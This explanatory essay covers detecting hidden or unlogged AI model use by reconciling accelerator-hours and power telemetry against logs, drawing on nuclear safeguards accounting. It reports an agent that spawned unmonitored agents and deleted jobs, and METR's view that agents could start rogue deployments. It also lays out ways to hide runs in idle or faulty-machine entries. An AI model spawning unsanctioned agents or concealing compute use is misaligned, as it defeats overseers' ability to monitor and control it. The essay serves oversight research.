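# Reconciling compute and energy use against logged inference to find hidden model use

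## Why a complete-looking log may miss model use

Compute accounting compares the amount of computing a set of machines performed with the amount their declared work would require. Researchers who study the oversight of AI developers have proposed it as a way to find undeclared work, including unlogged inference. Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, and it is unlogged when it doesn't appear in the log an overseer relies on. A log is complete if it records every use of a model within a stated boundary, such as one company's data centres over one month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, treats checking for completeness as a separate task. Even after verifiers confirm that everything in a declaration is accurate and permitted, they must still find out whether anything is missing.

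Suppose an engineer at an AI company has administrator rights on one of its computing clusters. Colleagues use the company's newest model through an internal service that identifies the user, passes the prompt to the model, returns the answer and records the request in a log. The engineer instead loads a copy of the model onto some test machines and sends it prompts directly. The model answers just as well, but the log has no record of these prompts because they never went through the service.

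The log has the same contents whether or not the engineer ran the model, so any test that uses only the log returns the same result in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and an auditor who thought there was a 2% chance that the engineer ran the model would still think so after reading the log. Tamper-evident logs chain entries together so that a later deletion breaks the chain, but they protect only the entries that the software wrote in the first place.

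In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an apparently accidental case of roughly this kind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security writer, recounts it from the company's own report. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an open-ended task to an agent (a model that acts through software tools) on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and people found out when one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It is hard to see what would have revealed the run if the agent had deleted nothing.

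The same commentary describes another gap, which Anthropic could partly repair afterwards. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting on traffic from outside contractors switched off both the classifiers that block biological misuse and the logging of classifier flags. The log therefore showed no flags for about 133 million exchanges, just as it would have if none of them had contained anything worrying. Unlike in the first incident, Anthropic had a separate record of the same events, because it had retained transcripts. It ran a new classifier over them and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

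### What a hidden run leaves on the machines

A run that bypasses the logging service still uses a chip's time and electricity. To detect such runs from this usage, an auditor needs to know roughly how inference affects a machine's chip activity and power draw.

Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and inference logs commonly record the number of tokens in and out. In the first phase, prefill, the chips can process all the prompt's tokens together. In the second, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each. Operators usually decode many users' answers side by side, so that each pass generates a token for every answer. A private copy of the model that serves one person can't share passes among users, so it tends to use more machine time per token than the official service.

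The chips are accelerators, such as GPUs, TPUs and similar hardware for the arithmetic of neural networks. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator available or in use for one hour, so a company with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves. It can be low even when the chip is busy for the whole hour. This often happens in decode, because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. An auditor therefore has to check whether a given record measures time occupied or arithmetic performed.

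Scheduler logs and power telemetry are records of the machines themselves. A scheduler assigns jobs to machines, and its log typically lists each job's owner, the accelerators it received, and its start and end times. Power telemetry is the stream of readings from electricity meters, which may be inside the chips, in the racks or on the building's supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power used behind a facility's meter as a fixed overhead plus the AI workload's draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers meters physically separate from the chips, which an overseer could add to existing data centres and secure against tampering. According to the paper, it is an open question how tightly such readings can limit hidden computing.

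If the engineer reserved the test machines through the scheduler, its log has an entry for them, perhaps under an uninformative label such as "regression test". If the engineer logged in to the machines directly, there may be no entry, and the machines count as idle. Either way, the machines draw more power than idle ones. None of these records contains the prompts. At best, they could show that forty accelerators ran all night on undeclared work, and a person would then have to find out what that work was.

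### Why the gap matters for concentration of power

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and perhaps only internally, and warn that a company could use them to accumulate power undetected. Customers reach a model through interfaces that meter and log their use, but staff may have much deeper access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that some internal users can change a system's instructions and its connections to other tools, and that an employee with the right permissions could use it to cause harm.

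Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most developed account of where this could lead in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI systems better than the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and cyber offence could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. One route they describe is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest models for themselves. In the extreme case, a single person has millions of copies working on the takeover.

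Several of the recommendations concern records. Companies should log internal AI use and review the logs for signs that someone tried to bypass security or build a secret loyalty (a hidden allegiance) into a model. The review should consider patterns across many sessions and the user's role and duties, since some misuse is invisible in any single session. Access to models without guardrails could run only through interfaces that log and monitor it. Companies should also share information about who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, and independent auditors should have deep enough access to verify it. This last recommendation goes beyond better logging, because a verifiable compute figure can be compared with the declared uses.

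Davidson and colleagues regard senior insiders as the most significant threat to a company's security measures, because executives may hold or demand permissions that let them bypass those measures. The people whose model use most needs logging are therefore also the best placed to avoid the log. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but they think even marginal improvements would reduce the risk.

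They add that after-the-fact review helps significantly only when the wrongdoer needs many bad responses from the model. This limit is more severe for compute accounting, because one prompt takes so little machine time that reconciling accelerator-hours will never reveal it. The method might find a covert campaign, which is a sustained and deliberately unrecorded use of a model for one purpose, such as months of strategic planning by many copies.

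### Coverage figures and their denominators

Developers have begun to publish figures for how much internal use they monitor. OpenAI stated in March 2026 that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic, with the remainder coming mainly from bespoke or local setups. The meaning of that figure depends on what the total includes and who counted it. If the total is only the traffic that OpenAI's own tools recorded, prompts that bypassed those tools are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so they don't affect the percentage. The mention of bespoke setups suggests that the total also includes some traffic those tools didn't record, but OpenAI can only count setups it knows about.

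Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that offline monitoring was expanded to "most other forms" of internal agentic use of its frontier models, but it gives no total, so readers can't tell how much "most" covers. The company's risk report of the same month, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, acknowledged more explicitly that offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" in clusters with very sensitive resources.

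The share of use that a company logs is different from the share of logged use that it reviews. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists monitors that review some categories of internal traffic without subsampling and others at rates down to 0.02%, or one item in 5,000. A low review rate doesn't mean that a log is incomplete, and a company that reviews every entry can still miss use that was never logged.

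Better disclosure would help with some of this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report how they monitor internal access and whether they log all interactions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes similar disclosures about who has access to internal models and what logging exists. But an honest company could report that it logs everything and be wrong, because it does not know that an engineer is using a model without logging.

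### Two verifiers

What counts as a useful second record depends on who is checking, and there are two quite different situations.

Suppose a company's board or auditor suspects an insider of hiding model use, and most of the company is honest and wants the answer. The service log, the scheduler's history and the electricity readings may belong to three different teams, so an engineer who wants them to agree has to falsify all three or persuade other people to help. Ordinary company records can then be very useful, but they become less so the more senior the suspect is. If the suspect is a chief executive who can give orders to all three teams, the board can rely on the records little more than an outsider could.

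In the other situation, an outside body, such as a regulator or a treaty inspectorate, faces the whole company. Baker and colleagues call the two sides the Verifier and the Prover, and their Prover may be a private institution or a government. The operator, which runs the accelerators and declares what ran on them, also produces every record the outsider would compare. It could write a false log and a scheduler history to match. An outsider with only these documents can check whether they are consistent, but a careful operator will have made sure that they are. This is a reason to use instruments that the outsider controls, or can at least inspect.

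Outside bodies are some way from having such instruments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. They could redact this information, or leave the pilot silently before approving any of it for publication. METR says it did not design the exercise for robust accountability.

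The pilot covered another kind of hidden use, in which AI agents start the run themselves. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. The accounting is the same whoever starts a run, because unauthorised agents take up accelerators just as the engineer does.

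### The balance in words

The comparison that either verifier would like to make fits on one line:

*available computing = explained work + idle or lost time + residual*

Available computing is the amount the machines inside the boundary could have supplied, measured for instance in accelerator-hours. Explained work is the computing used for logged inference, training, tests and anything else the operator says ran. Idle or lost time is when machines were waiting, broken or restarting. The residual is what remains after subtracting explained work and idle or lost time from available computing, and it includes measurement errors and sloppy bookkeeping as well as any hidden use.

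Suppose, for illustration, that declared work explains 6.1 million of the company's 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a month, and idle or lost time accounts for another million. The residual is 100,000 accelerator-hours, which is only 1.4% of the total but enough to run about 139 accelerators continuously for the month.

Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to much larger operations, which use thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. The minimum is about 2,000 chips for two months, or 2.9 million accelerator-hours. They doubt that external sensors would reliably catch small deployments, which could fall within the sensors' margins of error, and they acknowledge that a frontier model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous. An insider's campaign could easily be small enough to go undetected, depending on how small an honest company can make its residual.

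A small residual doesn't rule out hidden model use either. Someone hiding a run would want it counted under another heading, such as a test that never took place or idle time on machines that were busy, so each of those entries needs its own evidence. The equation also covers only machines inside the boundary, so a cluster the verifier doesn't know about adds nothing to either side. Nuclear inspectors have faced both problems for decades when doing the same subtraction with uranium and plutonium, where the remainder is called "material unaccounted for."

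## How nuclear safeguards test for missing material

A plant that processes nuclear material keeps its books much as a warehouse does. The operator starts from a known stock, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves and compares the result with what is there. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2022), which inspects civilian nuclear plants for signs that a state is diverting material to weapons, sets out the sum in its *Safeguards Glossary*:

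*MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory. The book inventory is the amount the plant should have, calculated as opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. The physical inventory is the closing stock the operator measures. Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and then measures 590 kg. The book inventory is 600 kg, so MUF is 10 kg. A negative MUF would mean that the plant measured more plutonium than its books show.

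Each balance covers one material balance area, which may be a whole plant or part of one. The operator must be able to measure all material that crosses the area's boundary, and all material inside it at the end of the balance period. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, but they add boundaries where material has to be measured. The balance period runs from one physical inventory to the next, usually a year. Inspectors then check the operator's inventory list and measure some of the items themselves.

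### Why an honest plant rarely gets zero

At most reactors, the fuel comes in intact assemblies that inspectors can count and identify, so MUF should be exactly zero, and the IAEA investigates any other result. A reprocessing plant is harder to check because it chops up spent fuel and dissolves it in acid to extract the plutonium and uranium. The operator can't count a liquid, so it has to calculate how much plutonium is in a tank from, for example, the volume of the liquid and the concentration in a sample. Both measurements will be slightly off, so the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF at such plants even when nobody has taken anything.

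Some material also stays behind in the equipment. Lyman (2005), a critic of the IAEA's methods from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a bad case in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Plutonium powder built up inside a Japanese fuel-fabrication plant, and by 1994 its MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only with an uncertainty of about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment, the operator couldn't use this measurement to rule out that a bomb's worth had gone elsewhere. It spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the plant's gloveboxes (sealed cabinets for handling the powder), and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

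### The 3.3σ rule

An inspector who sees a MUF of 10 kg has to decide whether measurement error could easily have produced it. That depends on sigma (σ), the standard deviation MUF would have if nobody had diverted anything. The operator estimates the error in each term of the balance and combines them. If the four errors are independent, their variances add:

*σ² = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing)*

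Inspectors traditionally treat this estimate of σ as exact. They also assume that, with no loss, MUF follows a normal distribution around zero.

The inspector then picks a threshold above which MUF sets off an alarm. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645σ above the mean, so a threshold of 1.645σ gives a false alarm in 5% of balances where no material is missing. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary put the usual false-alarm rate at 5% or less, and the current edition gives 1% as an example.

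Now suppose that someone removes an amount L. MUF still has a standard deviation of σ, but its mean is L instead of zero. The chance of an alarm becomes

*P(alarm) = Φ(L/σ − 1.645)*

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A loss equal to the threshold has only a 50% chance of setting off the alarm, because measurement error is as likely to lower MUF as to raise it. For a 95% chance, the loss has to be another 1.645σ larger:

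*L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ*

An inspector who wants only 1% false alarms has to raise the threshold to 2.326σ, which raises the smallest loss that the test reliably detects to 3.97σ.

### Eight kilograms in seven and a half tonnes

The IAEA bases its detection goals on the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The agency also publishes the relative uncertainty it expects when a plant closes its material balance. It set these values in the 1970s from operating experience, and they range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for separate waste stores. The value for plutonium reprocessing is 1%.

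In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the 1% figure to Rokkasho, a Japanese plant with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. His result, as reported by Lyman, implies that about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium would pass through the plant annually. One percent of that is 75 kg, which puts the alarm threshold at 123 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss at 246 kg, or about 31 significant quantities.

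Material unaccounted for (MUF) of 123 kg would set off the alarm, and a loss of 246 kg would do so 95% of the time. Lyman therefore isn't quite right to say that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could be 95% certain it had occurred.

The formula gives a 6.2% chance of an alarm when 8 kg is missing, compared with 5% when nothing is missing, so the annual test is close to useless for a loss of that size. To detect an 8 kg loss reliably, the plant would need a σ of about 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of the year's plutonium and about one-thirtieth of the published figure.

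### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Taking more measurements can reduce the effect of random error, which differs each time someone measures the same thing and is as likely to be too high as too low. It doesn't reduce systematic error, which stays the same over a series of measurements, as when a badly calibrated scale adds 1% to every weight.

Suppose the 7.5 tonnes arrive in 1,000 batches of 7.5 kg, and the operator measures each batch with a random error of 1%, or 75 g. The errors largely cancel, so the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches. Its standard deviation is 75 g × √1,000, or 2.4 kg. If the 1% error is systematic, every measurement is off in the same direction and the total is off by 75 kg, even if the material is split into 10,000 smaller batches.

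Operators can estimate a systematic error by measuring a standard, a sample whose content they already know, and then correct for it. Some unknown bias remains, and in a plant that makes thousands of measurements a year, it can account for most of σ.

### Fast and slow losses

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which they take it in small amounts over a balance period. Closing the material balance more often makes abrupt diversion much easier to detect. If Rokkasho closed its balance every month with the same 1% uncertainty, applied to a twelfth of the plutonium, the monthly σ would be 6.2 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss would fall from 246 kg to about 20 kg.

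Part of this improvement comes from allowing more false alarms. If the results were independent, twelve tests a year at 5% each would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years with no loss. Keeping the yearly rate at 5% requires a monthly threshold of about 2.63σ, which raises the detectable loss to 27 kg.

Someone who took 8 kg evenly over the year would remove about 0.7 kg a month, far too little to show up in any one balance. Inspectors therefore also add up the material unaccounted for (MUF) over successive periods to get the cumulative MUF. Each closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so the stocks in between cancel out of the sum, along with any errors in measuring them. How well the sum reveals a loss depends on whether the remaining errors are random or systematic.

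| Test at Rokkasho, assuming 1% uncertainty | σ | Loss found 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One annual balance | 75 kg | 246 kg |
| One monthly balance, 5% false alarms per month | 6.2 kg | 20 kg |
| One monthly balance, 5% false alarms per year | 6.2 kg | 27 kg |
| Sum of twelve monthly balances, independent errors | 22 kg | 71 kg |
| Sum of twelve monthly balances, one shared systematic error | 75 kg | 246 kg |

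With a shared systematic error, someone who steals slowly is as safe under monthly accounting as under annual accounting.

A plain running total has another weakness. After several years it contains so much old measurement error that a new loss is hard to see. The statistician E. S. Page devised a version for industrial quality control in 1954 that avoids this by starting again from zero whenever the total falls too low:

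*S(new) = max(0, S(old) + MUF − k)*

Here k is a fixed allowance that the inspector subtracts each time, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a chosen level h. If k is 3 kg and h is 25 kg, S tends to fall by 3 kg in a month with no loss, so it stays near zero. A steady loss of 8 kg a month raises S by an average of 5 kg a month, which sets off the alarm after about five or six months. The inspector doesn't need to know when the loss began.

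Frequent balances require stock figures taken while the plant is running. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator maintains detailed figures with their uncertainties and gives the IAEA access to them almost immediately. If the material inside a piece of equipment can't be measured, the operator has to estimate it, which adds an error that the table leaves out. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin (1990), automation and remote handling could make material in new plants even less accessible.

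### Miller's criticism and the IAEA's answer

Miller's paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, compared these capabilities with the agency's goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month. At a large reprocessing plant, 8 kg is about 0.1% of a year's throughput, while typical accounting errors were about 1%. According to Lyman, Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by whether they met the goal, both for the credibility of international inspections and because strict accounting would help deter theft by insiders.

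The IAEA had previously acknowledged the gap by using a second, more lenient goal based on what measurements at a given plant could achieve. Miller's 246 kg comes from that goal. The agency left it out of its revised criteria of 1991. Lyman notes that some people saw the omission as tightening standards, but suggests it could also have been a way to hide an embarrassing number.

A MUF test also works only if the records are truthful, which better measurements alone would not ensure. The IAEA distinguishes several ways to evade the test. In "diversion into MUF", the thief leaves the loss in the accounts and relies on σ being large enough to hide it. In "diversion into D", the accounts list the stolen material as still present, so MUF looks normal. Inspectors can detect this only by taking their own measurements of containers. D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors'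 figures, scaled up from a sample, and MUF minus D gives the inspectors' own estimate of what is missing. The IAEA also watches for "MUF tuners", such as unverified entries for waste, which an operator could inflate until MUF reached a convenient value.

To address these limits, the agency combines accounting with containment and surveillance, which means seals, cameras and physical barriers. Since the early 1970s, safeguards agreements have made accounting the measure "of fundamental importance" and containment and surveillance "important complementary measures". With cameras and seals in place, a thief who takes little enough to stay within measurement error must also find a way out that none of them covers, although they don't reduce σ. This approach is reasonable, but it provides a different kind of assurance. An inspector can calculate the chance that a balance reveals a 100 kg loss,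 but the chance that the cameras cover every way out is much harder to quantify.

### Tokai

An innocent shortfall can take a long time to explain, as it did at the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan. According to Dawn, a ministry official said in January 2003 that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than expected. The shortfall would have been enough for about 25 bombs.

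The final figures come from MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry on the plant's corrected accounts. The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between the amount the sender reports shipping and the amount the plant measures on receipt. The power stations' operators had calculated the plutonium in the spent fuel with a computer model of how fuel changes in a reactor. Tokai made the first measurement, after dissolving the fuel.

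A working group from the government, the IAEA and the plant's operator traced 147 kg of the difference:

- 106 kg had gone into tanks of liquid waste with the sludge washed off filters, bypassing the tank where the plant measured incoming plutonium.
- 29 kg had decayed radioactively before the plant measured it. The accounts had allowed for such decay only since 1994.
- 12 kg had stuck to discarded pieces of fuel casing. The operator measured it with a neutron detector that it had developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

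The group arrived at the largest figure by using improved analysis of the waste tanks and estimating the plutonium in waste that the plant had already turned into glass. The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9% of all the plutonium processed, which MEXT considered reasonable given measurement and calculation errors. The IAEA confirmed the corrected figures in time for the April 2003 report, and MEXT conceded that the correction had taken too long.

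Lyman questions how the operator could be so precise about plutonium in waste, which is notoriously hard to measure. Even 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, so the accounts alone couldn't rule out a theft. MEXT also pointed to seals, surveillance and inspections, and reported that, based on all these activities, the IAEA saw no sign of diversion.

### THORP

At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, the accounts revealed a real loss that other systems had missed. A pipe carrying dissolved fuel to a measuring tank began to leak before 28 August 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. The liquid collected on the floor of a heavily shielded cell. In January 2005 the pipe broke completely and the leak sped up, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, which draws on the British safety regulator's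 investigation.

THORP's safety case assumed that staff would detect such a leak within days. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, explain why they didn't. A float had stuck in the gauge that should have shown the rising liquid, and staff were used to ignoring the gauge's alarms. Staff were also supposed to sample the floor drains every three months, but between November 2003 and April 2005 they obtained only one sample from the relevant drain, in August 2004. It contained uranium, and nobody followed it up.

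In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference, Lyman reports. The difference had taken months to show up in the accounts because staff compiled the figures at the end of each reprocessing campaign, and the calculations could take more than a month. On 20 April a camera inspection found the leak, which amounted to 83,000 litres, according to the US Department of Energy bulletin *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). Livens and Bodel put the contents at 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, though Lyman gives 190 kg of plutonium. All the liquid had stayed inside the cell, and the operator recovered it.

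Even the lower figure is 20 significant quantities. In the annual test for Rokkasho, a loss of 160 kg would set off the alarm only 69% of the time. The delay at THORP is also hard to reconcile with a 2001 paper in which the operator and European inspectors called near-real-time accountancy there "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said that its accounting system was meant for overall balances and was not designed to track material closer to real time. Lyman concludes that the 2001 claim was a bluff.

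### How far the method carries over to computing

At both Tokai and THORP, plutonium went missing before the plant had measured it. Even perfectly accurate measuring tanks could not reveal the loss, which appeared only when their measurements were compared with a separate estimate of what should have arrived. Unlogged inference poses the same problem because it never reaches the service that writes the log.

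Unlike computing, however, plutonium can be measured again. Tokai's operator went back to waste that was years old, and the fabrication plant reduced its MUF by cleaning out the gloveboxes. An accelerator-hour is gone once it passes, whether it was idle or used for a hidden run. There is no stock to carry over, so the opening and closing terms disappear and only flows remain. A verifier who doubts last March's figures can only re-examine the records from that month. If nobody kept the records, or if the suspect had the only copy, the discrepancy may never be resolved.

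The two sides of a compute balance are also measured in different units. Plutonium can be measured in grams throughout a plant, but a token log has to be converted into expected accelerator-hours, and the computing needed per token depends on the model, the length of the prompt and how many answers the machine is generating at once. This conversion is therefore more like the reactor calculation at Tokai than like weighing. If the conversion factor is 5% too low, it underestimates the computing for every token it covers, so the error doesn't average out, even over a trillion tokens.

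Estimating σ would also be harder. The IAEA estimates measurement error from paired operator and inspector measurements taken over many past inspections, and it excludes mistakes such as copying errors. In a data centre, mislabelled jobs and informally borrowed machines could make up much of the residual even when the operator is honest. A few large mistakes might matter more than many small ones, in which case the normal distribution would be a poor guide to the false-alarm rate. Residuals from months that the verifier has good reason to trust would be a better basis for the threshold than the factor of 1.645.

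Computing has no equivalent of the 8 kg either. That number is based on what it takes to make a bomb, whereas the amount of inference that could do serious harm depends on the model and on what someone wants from it. The 3.3σ rule can give the smallest hidden campaign that a balance would reliably reveal, but not whether a smaller one would be harmless. Verifiers would also have less time to react. The IAEA's one-month goal for separated plutonium roughly matches the time needed to turn it into bomb parts, while a model's answer is usable as soon as it appears. A verifier might still catch a campaign lasting several months before it ends.

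Data centres are easier to check in one respect, because chips are separate objects, like the fuel assemblies at a reactor, so an inspector can count them and expect a discrepancy of exactly zero. Multiplying the count by the hours in the month gives the available accelerator-hours with almost no measurement error, which is impossible for plutonium in solution. But operators could still deceive an inspector who only counts. The IAEA sometimes inspects several nuclear plants at once because an operator might borrow material from another plant to fill a gap during an inspection. An operator that had moved chips to a secret site could likewise fill the empty racks with borrowed chips, unless the inspector also checked which chips they were.

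## Counting accelerator-hours from inventory and scheduler records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) cites the IAEA's inspections of nuclear material as a precedent and proposes three controls on large training runs. Each chip's firmware (its built-in software) would occasionally save a copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the chip's memory. The chips' owner would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would check it against the saved copies on a random sample of chips. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could build up a stock and declare only part of it.

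Shavit's proposal aims to catch forbidden training, and it acknowledges that people could copy a finished model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer chips. But it already works somewhat like a reconciliation, because an owner would show that no forbidden run took place partly by proving which other runs did.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues defined compute accounting as estimating how much computing a customer had consumed on a particular cluster, which covers only one side of the reconciliation. Baker and colleagues proposed that the verifier estimate both the sources of compute and its uses, and check that they match. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued that physical inspections of data centres could often stand in for technical methods that don't exist yet.

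They chose compute over the other things AI developers need because high-end chips are specialised and bulky. Because the chips are specialised, a verifier who counts them has little reason to look at unrelated activities. Algorithms are about as specialised, but they have almost no physical footprint, and neither does training data. Skilled researchers also do other work. Water has many other uses, and some data centres need very little of it for cooling. Electricity is the closest alternative, but it is hard to trace a power plant's output to all its users, and a developer could spread its chips over many sites to make their demand less conspicuous.

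This argument is weaker for small operations. Forty accelerators in eight-chip servers take up about one rack, which is easy to overlook in a large data centre.

### Which machines count

Any balance requires a list of the machines it covers. Baker and colleagues treat accounting for known data centres and finding hidden ones as separate tasks because they need different methods. If an engineer copies a model onto servers rented through a personal account, the company's own accelerator-hours can still balance.

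Even an honest developer may find it hard to list the accelerators that should be counted. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending. Google DeepMind's parent company, by contrast, owns a huge number of chips but rents many of them to other firms or uses them for something else. A list based on ownership would therefore leave out most of Anthropic's computing and include far too much of Google's. It would be better to list every accelerator on which the developer's staff or systems could run its models during the period, with the dates when that access began and ended.

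Renting helps the auditor because cloud companies commonly bill by the chip-hour, so their invoices are a second record that the developer didn't write. An insider who hid rented machines from the inventory would still have to explain the bill. But the bill may cover all reserved hours, used or not.

Fleets also contain different kinds of chip. Epoch AI converts them to "H100-equivalents" by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million. The conversion is useful for comparing companies, but an hour on a TPUv7 is still one accelerator-hour. An auditor can avoid confusion by keeping a separate balance for each type of chip.

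Separate balances for each cluster also help, because a small percentage error in a company-wide total can hide many accelerator-hours. Nuclear plants use small material balance areas for the same reason. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That many H100s would supply about 1.2 billion accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. A 0.01% error in that total would be 122,000 hours, enough to run 170 H100s continuously for the month.

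### One cluster over one month

Suppose a company has a cluster of 125 servers with eight accelerators each. In a 30-day month, these 1,000 accelerators could supply 720,000 accelerator-hours. To find out how many were active, an auditor subtracts the time when they were unavailable or doing nothing:

| Step | Hours subtracted | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Installed: 1,000 accelerators × 720 hours | – | 720,000 |
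| Powered off | 14,400 | 705,600 |
| Faulty | 9,600 | 696,000 |
| Working, but not reserved by any job | 96,000 | 600,000 |
| Reserved, with no program loaded | 144,000 | 456,000 |
| Reserved, with a program loaded but inactive | 90,000 | 366,000 |

In this example, the company switched off five servers for half the month, and another five each spent ten days waiting for repairs. One broken accelerator often puts the whole server out of action, so the auditor has to count all eight of the server's accelerators as unavailable.

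The last two subtractions use proportions from a real cluster. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the reserved time, for instance while a job was still downloading a model. For another 15%, a program was loaded but showed almost no activity. The GPUs were active for the remaining 61%.

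Restarts appear mainly in these two idle rows. Suppose a training job on 512 accelerators crashes 20 times in the month and takes half an hour to restart each time. It keeps its reservation throughout, so the restarts waste 5,120 reserved accelerator-hours. If the job saves its progress hourly, each crash also loses half an hour of training on average, and repeating that work takes another 5,120 accelerator-hours. The repeated hours count as active, but they end up in the residual if the company declares only the computing that the finished run needed.

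The subtracted hours total 354,000, almost as many as the active hours. A covert campaign on 40 accelerators would use 28,800 hours, so an auditor who accepted the subtractions without checking could miss twelve campaigns of that size. Someone could run one on machines listed as broken, on machines nobody had reserved, or inside a supposedly idle reservation.

### What schedulers and chips record

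Slurm, a scheduler common on research and training clusters, records each job's name, owner, accelerators and times, and whether it completed, failed or was cancelled. Multiplying the number of accelerators by the running time gives the allocated hours. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) calls this "GPU-occupied time" and counts it whether or not the job used the chips.

Kubernetes, which many companies use to run online services, places containers (packaged programs) on machines and keeps them running. A container that serves a model can hold its accelerators for months, regardless of how many requests it receives. Kubernetes deletes its event records after an hour by default, so the auditor may have no usable history unless the operator exported the records to another system.

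Both schedulers record only what people ask them to run, so they miss the engineer's direct login. Job names can also mislead an auditor, because users choose them. Lei and colleagues sorted jobs into training, serving and other work by searching the names for keywords, and they warn that the categories are rough.

A job's recorded status can be accurate but misleading. Konishi and colleagues studied a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s while a single project used it to develop medical language models. Cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of the allocated time, often because the researchers set a generous limit on the length of training and stopped the job once the model had learned enough. An auditor who excluded cancelled jobs as wasted time would have missed most of the cluster's real work.

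Telemetry from the chips can show what happened during a reservation. Lei and colleagues recorded each GPU's power draw, processor and memory activity, clock speed and data transfers once a second, then used timestamps to match these readings to Slurm's records. The compressed data took up 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day, so the 125-server cluster would produce at most 12.5 gigabytes a day, which is little enough to keep.

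They discarded readings that they couldn't reliably match to a job, which makes sense in a study of energy use. An auditor should look at those readings first, because the engineer's direct login would show up as an active GPU with no job attached.

The "GPU utilisation" figure in Nvidia's standard tools can mislead because it measures the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, however little arithmetic it performed. On the Japanese cluster, jobs that used 17 to 32 servers had a median of 98.4% on this kind of measure, but benchmark training runs on the same machines achieved only 36% to 41% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. GPU utilisation helps an auditor count active hours, but the amount of computing done in those hours also depends on the arithmetic rate the chips achieved.

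### Idle and faulty machines in published studies

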